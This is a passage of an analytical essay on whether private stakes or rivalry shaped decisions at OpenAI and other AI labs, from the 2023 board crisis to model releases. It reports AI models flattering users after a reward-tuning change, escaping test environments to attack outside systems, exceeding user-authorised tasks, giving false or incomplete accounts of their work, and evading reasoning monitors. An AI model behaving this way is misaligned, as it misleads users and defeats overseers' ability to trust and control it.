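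Executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer shocked many employees, but OpenAI's charter allows for something like it. The charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival comes close to building highly capable AI first. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No'".

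The board gave way after five days, and Altman returned. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. The share sale went ahead early in 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

### Did money defeat the board?

On one reading, the board did the job the charter gave it, and people with money at stake overruled it. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and several senior colleagues have since said under oath that they distrusted him. Staff stood to lose the largest payment of their lives, and some also had personal ties to Altman. According to Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, Brockman's first pay at OpenAI was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, a private investment firm, and Musk was not told immediately.

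On the other reading, almost the whole company defended itself against four people who had acted in secret on evidence they had barely checked. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had interests too. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported asking her to leave the board, so her seat was in question when she voted. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service that partly competed with ChatGPT. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. None of this shows that the directors voted for private reasons, just as the tender offer doesn't show that the staff acted for private reasons.

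The staff letter is weaker evidence of greed than it looks. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so around half of those who could sign in November were newcomers, who would generally have had few shares ready to sell. Even if everyone who refused was a newcomer, about nine in ten newcomers signed. The coming share sale can't easily explain that, although newcomers also hoped their shares would be valuable one day, and it takes some courage to refuse when everyone else on your team has signed.

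Some signed for reasons of safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy, testified that she supported Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever said he changed sides for a similar reason, to save the company from destruction. He also said he had not been worried about losing his shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. By May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. His shares alone can't explain both of his decisions, because he first acted against his financial interest and then, within days, in line with it.

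After Altman returned, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, and it acted within its powers, although his conduct did not require his removal. The summary supports parts of both readings, but it was published by the side that won the dispute.

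If the directors who reinstated Altman believed that the company would otherwise collapse, giving in was not internal capture. The same reasoning applies to the case of the six engineers who threatened to resign over a design. The dismissal itself was a mistake judged by the preferences of nearly all OpenAI's members, but it might have been right under the charter if the accusations were true and serious enough. The directors never published the evidence that would have let anyone check.

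### Owning shares in the supplier

Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). A trial exhibit also listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Those stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists the largest as $1.7 billion in Helion (which is trying to build a fusion power plant), $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences.

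A stake in a supplier can distort a chief executive's decisions more if he owns no shares in his own company. Suppose he owns 30 per cent of the supplier and his company overpays it by $100 million. He gains $30 million. If he also owned 5 per cent of his own company, he would lose $5 million on those shares, reducing his net gain to $25 million.

Altman says he stayed out of the decisions. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when Helion agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy, and that he did not sign the agreement. On a deal with Reddit, in which he held shares, he said that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms. However, he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to consider working with Helion, and had vouched for the deal, so he may already have put the subject on the agenda when he recused himself. GeekWire reported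 that he chaired Helion's board while "a huge percentage" of his work at OpenAI went into finding energy and computing power. He left that board in March 2026.

Some of the holdings are poor evidence that private interests swayed a decision. OpenAI agreed a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman had a stake worth $3.2 million. OpenAI badly needed chips, and so small a stake probably doesn't explain so large a deal.

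The more serious allegation concerns investment. Altman reportedly asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion and pushed for it to fund Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office has a stake. The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which also found shareholders who doubted that he should lead OpenAI to a listing, some of whom suggested replacing him with Taylor, the board's chairman. Taylor called Altman "uniquely qualified" to run the company, and his endorsement carries some weight because he might have gained from withholding it. Ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to examine the matter, and a House committee has asked Altman how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest, but neither request is a finding against him.

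### What the trial decided

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted $150 billion in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. That restructuring had made the business a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26 per cent of the shares, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time and about $200 billion by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That wealth doesn't show whether the foundation still puts its mission first.

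Musk had interests of his own, since he owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI called his suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Altman testified that Musk demanded complete control of the planned business in 2017. He also testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk said perhaps he should pass control to his children. Musk's side replied that he had given about $38 million to a charity and wanted it to remain one.

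On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, and a separate antitrust claim remained open (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The testimony is therefore better evidence than the verdict of how OpenAI made its decisions, though every witness had a side or a reputation to protect.

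### When to list, and who runs what

A stock market listing would let OpenAI's staff and early investors sell their shares freely. Altman wanted one as early as the last quarter of 2026. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, reportedly thought that OpenAI was not ready, and questioned whether its slowing revenue growth could support about $600 billion of planned spending on servers. She also pointed out that much of a recent $122 billion funding round was due to come from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power and chips to OpenAI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, adds that Altman then left her out of several discussions about servers and capital.

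If he did, the board should worry about whether it was still getting her figures. But Altman already knew her view, and a disagreement about timing can be honest. A company that needs huge sums for computing power has reason to list before its rivals use up investors' money, while its finance chief has reason to be careful because she has to vouch for the accounts and will take much of the blame if they disappoint. By August, people close to OpenAI expected the listing to slip to 2027.

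OpenAI had also reorganised nearly six times in 2026 by then. Insiders told the Financial Times that executives were competing for Altman's attention amid intense "political" manoeuvring, and that Brockman was expanding his influence as others left. Several executives had moved to new or loosely defined posts shortly before leaving. In August, Brockman called Denise Dresser, who had been chief revenue officer for eight months, and told her that her time was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Some employees said they were exhausted and saw the tender offer as a way out.

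OpenAI replied that it moves at an unusual pace and isn't afraid to change its structure, and that the departures were part of simplifying the company before a listing. One large investor thought such a clear-out fairly normal. Competition could also explain much of the upheaval. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, while Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $47 billion by May, although the two companies count sales through partners differently. Loyal leaders whose company had just lost its lead might also reorganise repeatedly. The jostling for Altman's attention looks like influence activities, but nobody has published evidence that it changed how OpenAI allocated money or computing power.

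### The president's political money

Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums. They had given half by the summer of 2026. The network opposes candidates who want stricter state rules for AI. It spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and narrowly lost a primary for Congress. It says it supports federal rules and opposes only rules that would stifle innovation.

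Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion, so he would recover the $50 million in donations if lighter rules raised the company's value by 0.17 per cent. Every other shareholder would gain in proportion, so his private interest would come at the company's expense only if the donations also damaged OpenAI. Brockman has said his political giving serves OpenAI's mission.

Many staff thought the donations did damage. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's relationship with the network. On 1 June, OpenAI said in a statement that it did not direct Leading the Future and that no outside political group spoke for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that the statement was complete. Lehane had advised on setting up the network, and the head of its affiliate Build American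 AI had told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement, and that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to the affiliate.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC on the other side. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to binding rules. His argument is sincere, but it also raises the value of his own field. Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode, thought the donations showed that OpenAI's staff felt free to oppose their leaders openly.

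At the end of September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million because it had become "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, obtained internal messages that show how staff had pressed him. According to an Arabic summary of the messages in الإمارات اليوم's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), staff warned that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive people to Anthropic. Some of the same people whose power to leave had rescued Brockman and Altman in 2023 were now using it against Brockman, in support of stricter rules. Their shares could also explain this, since a company heading for a listing needs its reputation, but so could their convictions.

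### Control at the other companies

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and designed a company in which investors would not have final control. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In 2025 they chose Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, for the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic and also sell it computing power.

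Anthropic's staff own shares too, and by December 2025 the company had hired lawyers to prepare for a possible listing, the Financial Times reported. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That weakens the case that they want money for themselves, but they still gain from a higher share price because it gives them more to donate to causes they care about. Anthropic also has political interests. In February 2026 it gave $20 million of company money to a group that supports AI safeguards. Its leaders may believe in those safeguards, which may also suit a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals. The trust has not yet been tested in a public dispute like OpenAI's, so it is unclear whether the trustees could dismiss a popular chief executive if most of the staff threatened to follow him.

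Google DeepMind has no such body. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research that might help competitors. A former DeepMind scientist called being unable to publish a career killer. Business Insider reported that contracts barred some of DeepMind's British staff from joining a rival for up to a year. Google said it used such terms selectively. Threatening to leave gives a researcher who must wait a year much less leverage than it gave OpenAI's staff, whom Microsoft had offered immediate jobs.

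At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of the shares but holds most of the votes, so no board could remove him the way OpenAI's removed Altman. Groups below him can gain or lose standing quickly. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at its long-established research laboratory, but spared the new team Zuckerberg had recruited with enormous pay offers. Meta said that smaller teams would make decisions faster.

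Musk has comparable control over xAI. He founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by 2024. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it while he was in charge of both. Like Snyder's single rulers, Zuckerberg and Musk bear much of the loss from their own mistakes, but they can also treat their private aims as the company's, and nobody else inside has enough votes to stop them.

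## What do the records of AI release decisions show?

Most of what outsiders know about release decisions concerns OpenAI. Its leaders have testified in court, its former staff have talked to reporters, and it has published a frank account of one failure. Much less is on record about Google, Meta and xAI, so OpenAI may look more troubled than its rivals simply because more insiders have described it.

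### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors who later voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board beforehand and that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4, its next large model, when staff heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Executives then decided to release a chatbot based on an older model as fast as they could. Anthropic had in fact built a chatbot by the summer of 2022, but was holding it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. If OpenAI's executives thought Anthropic was about to launch, they were wrong, but a united, loyal leadership could have made the same mistake on hearing the same rumour.

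OpenAI also expected little from the launch. It called ChatGPT a low-key research preview, and developers could already pay to use similar models. The highest guess in a staff bet was reportedly 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT had a million within five days. A chief executive who expects a minor demonstration may see no need to tell the board, though directors could reasonably want to hear about the company's first chatbot for the general public. Nobody has named a known danger that advance notice would have revealed to the board. Toner's complaint is therefore good evidence that the board was badly placed to supervise Altman, but not that it would have stopped the launch.

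According to 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit, GPT-4 was in use in India before it had gone through internal review, for which OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked his shares to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, had described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that its Indian test of the Bing search engine had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had included an early version of GPT-4. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, adds that the outside directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

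Microsoft wanted a search engine that could challenge Google, which would explain its hurry but not why nobody sought the joint safety board's approval, since reviewing a small trial need not have taken long. An engineer who thought a small trial needed no approval could have caused the lapse without any thought of private gain. Altman's and Brockman's silence came after the trial, so it can't have caused the lapse, but it left the directors less able to ask, before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, whether the review process worked.

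### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The company's leaders had set the date, and it had invited staff to a launch party before the tests for catastrophic risks began. Those tests took a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays a Washington Post report. Three people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

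OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had finished every test, but on a compressed timetable that was "just not the best way to do it".

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies often book launch events before they finish testing, which does no harm if a bad result would still stop the launch. It is hard to know whether a bad result would have stopped GPT-4o, because the tests didn't produce one in time. OpenAI did postpone the model's new voice feature to the autumn for more safety tests, so its leaders were willing to move some dates, but postponing one feature is easier than cancelling the launch.

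External pressure could explain the date. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, and a two-week delay would have let Google go first. Leaders acting in OpenAI's interest might have wanted to avoid that. The safety staff and the executives disagreed, but this may have been because they had different jobs, not only because they had different stakes. Someone who has to sign off a test will mind a short timetable more than someone who has to compete with Google.

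It is also unclear whether the decision was poor by OpenAI's own standards. The company's rules at the time allowed it to release models it rated "medium" or lower for catastrophic risk, and it published a medium rating for GPT-4o. But the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later internal analysis had put the model above OpenAI's limit for one risk, its ability to persuade people. OpenAI stood by its published rating. If the later analysis was right, a less hurried test might have changed the decision.

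### The update that users liked

A year later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

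Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It had also run an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of people using the old version. Both sets of results looked good. Experienced testers had also talked to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test required before launch measured it.

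OpenAI then chose to rely on the good figures despite a few people's unease. A week after the launch, it described that choice as "the wrong call".

The problem started in training, which works partly by scoring a model's answers in several ways and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If the main score counts for 80 per cent, the honest answer has the higher total, 7.2 to 5.8. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer does, 7 to 6. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main score in roughly this way.

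The A/B test was unlikely to catch the mistake, because it also measured what users liked, and a model trained to win approval will do well on such a test. OpenAI was in effect counting the same evidence twice. The testers' unease was one of the few signals that didn't depend on pleasing users.

The approval may have been the result of a faulty measure rather than a faction winning. The people who made the decision knew about the testers' doubts, and a panel with no stake in ChatGPT's growth might have approved the update based on the same charts. OpenAI also withdrew the update within four days. A faction determined to keep a popular product would probably have resisted for longer, although public ridicule after the launch made that difficult.

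The argument that a faction influenced the release depends on who favoured the A/B test results. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that people who received the update in the test were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, and that the staff responsible for the model's behaviour had objected to the update. A product manager whose standing depended on daily use would have had a private reason to trust the test. But growth was also one of OpenAI's aims, so anyone who wanted the update for that reason could have sincerely believed it was good for the company.

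On this evidence, a faulty measure explains the decision better than private interests do, though private interests may help explain why the measure was faulty. OpenAI had good data on what users liked but no launch test for flattery, even though its researchers were already studying related problems. An organisation that counts visits but not flattery favours its growth teams before anyone votes on an update, much as the insurance company Kerr described favoured overpayment by counting only complaints and delays. No public record shows who chose the tests or who was refused money for others, so we can't tell whether anyone intended this result.

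### Adult mode

After the April update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to human judgement. On 14 October 2025 it announced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. The council's role was to advise the company and ask questions, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The same day, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The Decoder reported that he hadn't told his staff first.

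OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" around the start of 2026. It would cover text but not explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Altman argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults". When OpenAI briefed its council in January 2026, every member opposed the plan. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get round the age check, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

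Figures supported their second fear. OpenAI's age-prediction software classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have let in as many as 12 million minors.

OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said adult mode was still coming. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* links the delay to the advisers' opposition. Problems with the age check alone could also explain it, since even a company concerned only about lawsuits against it would not want to send erotica to millions of teenagers.

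Altman had announced the feature himself, which attached his reputation to it, and staff find it awkward to object to a plan that their chief executive has announced before consulting them. Earlier, in August 2025, he had told an interviewer that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" into ChatGPT, and gave this as an example of turning down growth that would conflict with the company's long-term goals. xAI had launched a flirtatious animated companion a month before that interview, so competition may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that text for verified adults was a different matter. The advisers' objections reached the company before the launch, which did not go ahead as planned.

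### The emails about monitoring

The most direct written evidence that a release date outweighed a warning comes from OpenAI in 2026. Two employees emailed senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and the Indian newspaper DT Next republished its story. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations.

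Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some development. Employees told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved, but their account doesn't establish who answered the emails.

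At NASA and Nokia, people with bad news kept it from those above them. OpenAI's executives heard the bad news and went ahead anyway, so hidden information can't explain their decision. They may have thought the risk was small. Suppose better monitoring would have delayed a release by two weeks and cost OpenAI $100 million, while a serious breach would cost it $2 billion. The delay would have been worth accepting only if the monitoring reduced the chance of a breach by more than 5 percentage points. Nobody has published what the executives thought the chance was, or whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the later attacks.

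"On time" is also ambiguous. A date can matter because a rival is about to launch, which would be external competitive pressure, or because an executive has promised it and would be embarrassed to miss it, which would be a private interest. It can also matter because investors expect it, which could be either.

Reports from outside security researchers are a useful comparison because they did not threaten any launch date. In July researchers at the firm Hacktron told OpenAI about a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group said that its report of a serious flaw had languished until one of its members contacted friends at the company. If OpenAI was slow to act on security even when no release depended on it, the main reason it ignored the two employees may have been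 the weak habits of a fast-growing company rather than the release date.

Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. This weakens explanations that rely on particular people at OpenAI. However, Kokotajlo told the Times that he thought the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, and OpenAI has had the largest known number of such incidents.

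### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Its annual developer conference, where it usually shows new products, was due to start on 29 September.

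Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised without checking back, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that every safety decision involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains the trade-off by noting that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, but that a more persistent model is also more likely to exceed the limits a user has set.

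OpenAI's decision to cancel this release is the best counterexample to the view that deadlines and money always determine what it ships. The company had a launch planned, Anthropic was close behind or ahead, and the new model was better at some kinds of work, but the leadership cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns about the model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI had shipped a model despite a similar conflict between performance and behaviour. It promised afterwards to let bad behaviour block a launch, and that promise seems to have influenced the later decision.

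But by late September executives also had private reasons to be careful. A few days earlier OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after another security incident, and the press was asking who had ignored earlier warnings. An executive who released a model known to exceed its authority could have lost their job and damaged the company's planned stock-market listing if another accident followed. Leaders might therefore have cancelled the launch whether they were loyal to the organisation or purely selfish. The decision shows that safety staff can win an argument at OpenAI, though the circumstances made this one unusually easy to win.

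Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the safety test report OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as its users intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

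OpenAI held one model back partly because of how the model reported on its own work, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of such reporting. OpenAI may have fixed the more serious faults. Claiming to have done something that one hasn't is a worse fault than leaving out an obstacle, and OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Or it may have lowered its standards once press coverage had died down and its rival's listing was near. Choosing between these explanations would require GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests.

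### Staff who want models kept inside

A week after that release, more than two dozen people told the news site Axios about a wider dispute at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release the unreleased ones safely. Some employees want to keep future models for internal use only, some want the companies to stop training new ones, and others think the problems can be solved. Several employees said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

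OpenAI's spokesperson replied that its releases might slow down because it had tightened its safety rules. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson committed their company to keeping its next models private or to stopping training.

The fear about profit is a prediction, so it isn't evidence that a private interest has already changed a decision. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios named none of the employees and reported no response from executives to that charge. Still, the employees' financial stake is a reason to take them seriously, because people who own shares in an AI company have little to gain financially from telling a reporter that its best products may be impossible to sell. Anthropic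 had just gone public, and its shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning the story appeared.

Keeping a model inside the company can also serve private interests. The company would lose sales, but a few thousand employees and their executives would control the most capable AI and could use it to speed up their own research. A company can also do harm without releasing a model. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from models that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

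### Anthropic's openly stated reason

Anthropic's written safety policy now makes its decisions about pausing training depend on its rivals. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangerous abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while others raced ahead.

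The logic is the same as in the race models. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs two months to make a model safe, it can pause and still be four months ahead. If it is two weeks ahead, the same pause puts it six weeks behind a company that may be less careful. Under the old policy it would have paused in both cases, but the new one gives it an accepted reason to continue in the second.

Critics saw a company abandoning its best-known promise once it became expensive to keep. The new rule suits anyone at Anthropic who would rather not pause, because they now have to show only that the company's lead over competitors is small. Anthropic's leaders, who hold shares in the company, judge the size of that lead. Outsiders can't easily check claims about who is ahead, because they can compare only released models and the companies' best models are unreleased.

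A stated reason is easier to test than an unstated one. Anthropic's policy implies that it should wait if it has a clear lead and a dangerous model, so if it goes ahead anyway, it can't blame its rivals. None of OpenAI's decisions came with a condition like this, which is why people still argue about whether fear of Anthropic or Google drove them.

### The cases and the tests

| Case | Did the hurry continue without a close rival? | Did people with the same evidence divide by stake? | Did anyone keep bad news from the deciders? | Was the choice poor by the organisation's own goals at the time? |
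|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Can't tell; a rumoured rival prompted it | Unknown | The board reportedly had no notice, but no hidden danger is known | Probably not |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Can't tell; Microsoft was chasing Google | Unknown | Yes, from the safety board and, for a time, the directors | It bypassed a review; the harm is unclear |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Can't tell; Google's event was a day later | Safety staff and leaders divided, but their jobs differed | No sign of it | Disputed |
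| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Can't tell | Partly; some testers had doubts | No | Not on the measures OpenAI used |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Can't tell; xAI had a similar product | Advisers opposed Altman's plan, but their jobs differed | No | Yes, if launched with that age check |
| Monitoring emails, 2026 | Can't tell | Unknown | No; executives answered the warning | Depends on odds nobody has published |
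| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No hurry; OpenAI waited despite a rival | No sign of it | No | No |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | No decision yet | Staff disagree among themselves | Unknown | No decision yet |
| Anthropic's pause policy, February 2026 | Not yet tested | Unknown | No sign of it | Depends on how far ahead it is |

The table leaves out the fifth test, whether personal stakes changed while rivalry stayed the same, because it can't be applied to any of the cases. The two Astra decisions come closest. Executives had less to fear from the headlines in November than in September, but Anthropic's listing was also nearer and the model was different.

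The first column is nearly empty for a similar reason. OpenAI has rarely gone long without a serious competitor since 2022, so there are few periods without one in which to see whether it would slow down.

Nearly everyone who described these decisions had something to gain or lose, including Toner and the witnesses in Musk's lawsuit. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in its story about the emails. These interests don't make the accounts false. The Times saw the emails itself, but somebody chose which ones to show it.

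Two dozen unnamed sources are harder to dismiss than two, but readers can't tell how many of them worked on safety, how many had seen the models, or how many were repeating what a colleague had told them, as Sutskever did in his 2023 memo about Altman.

Company statements deserve more trust when they admit a mistake, as OpenAI's account of the April update does. But a company can still choose which mistake to admit. It is easier to admit relying on the wrong measurements than to admit wanting people to use the product more, and both could be true of the same launch.

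The most useful decisions to study would be those nobody has described. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, but outsiders have a detailed account of how it decided on just one of them. Perhaps a tester's objection stopped another update, or a product manager agreed to wait a month and nobody thought to mention it to a reporter. An executive may also have persuaded a colleague over lunch not to raise a concern, so there would be no email to leak.

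## Which safeguards reduce the problem?

People can influence a decision over lunch without leaving a record, so an organisation can't rely on detecting capture afterwards and has to make it harder in advance. At the lock company, the product chief had a bonus tied to a date, wrote the only summary and chaired the committee, which nobody could overrule. A safeguard that addresses only one of these conditions leaves the others in place. Changing her bonus, for instance, would do nothing about a head of marketing with a quarterly target to meet.

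### Sharing information and power

The simplest protection against a slanted summary is to give the committee the test results as well. Psychologists have studied this by giving each member of a group different facts, which point to the right answer only when combined. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that these groups were about eight times less likely to find the answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts, even though most members had no reason to hide anything. In a 2009 experiment by Toma and Butera, members who were made to compete with each other held back more of what only they knew.

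Giving executives the raw data can also fail, because five busy people may not read 400 pages of test results. A short second summary from someone with no stake in the date would probably help more.

The research on executive teams supports sharing power, up to a point. Shepherd and colleagues found no significant harm from politics where chief executives shared decisions widely, and Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found the most politics under the most dominant chief executives. A chief executive who wants honest advice should therefore consult most of the team. But neither study tested what happens when a team changes how it shares power, and teams that already work well together may share it more readily. A rule that forced a distrustful team to vote on everything might achieve nothing. Equal votes also don't remove private interests, as on the lock committee, where three of the five voters stood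 to gain from October.

### A safety office that can say no

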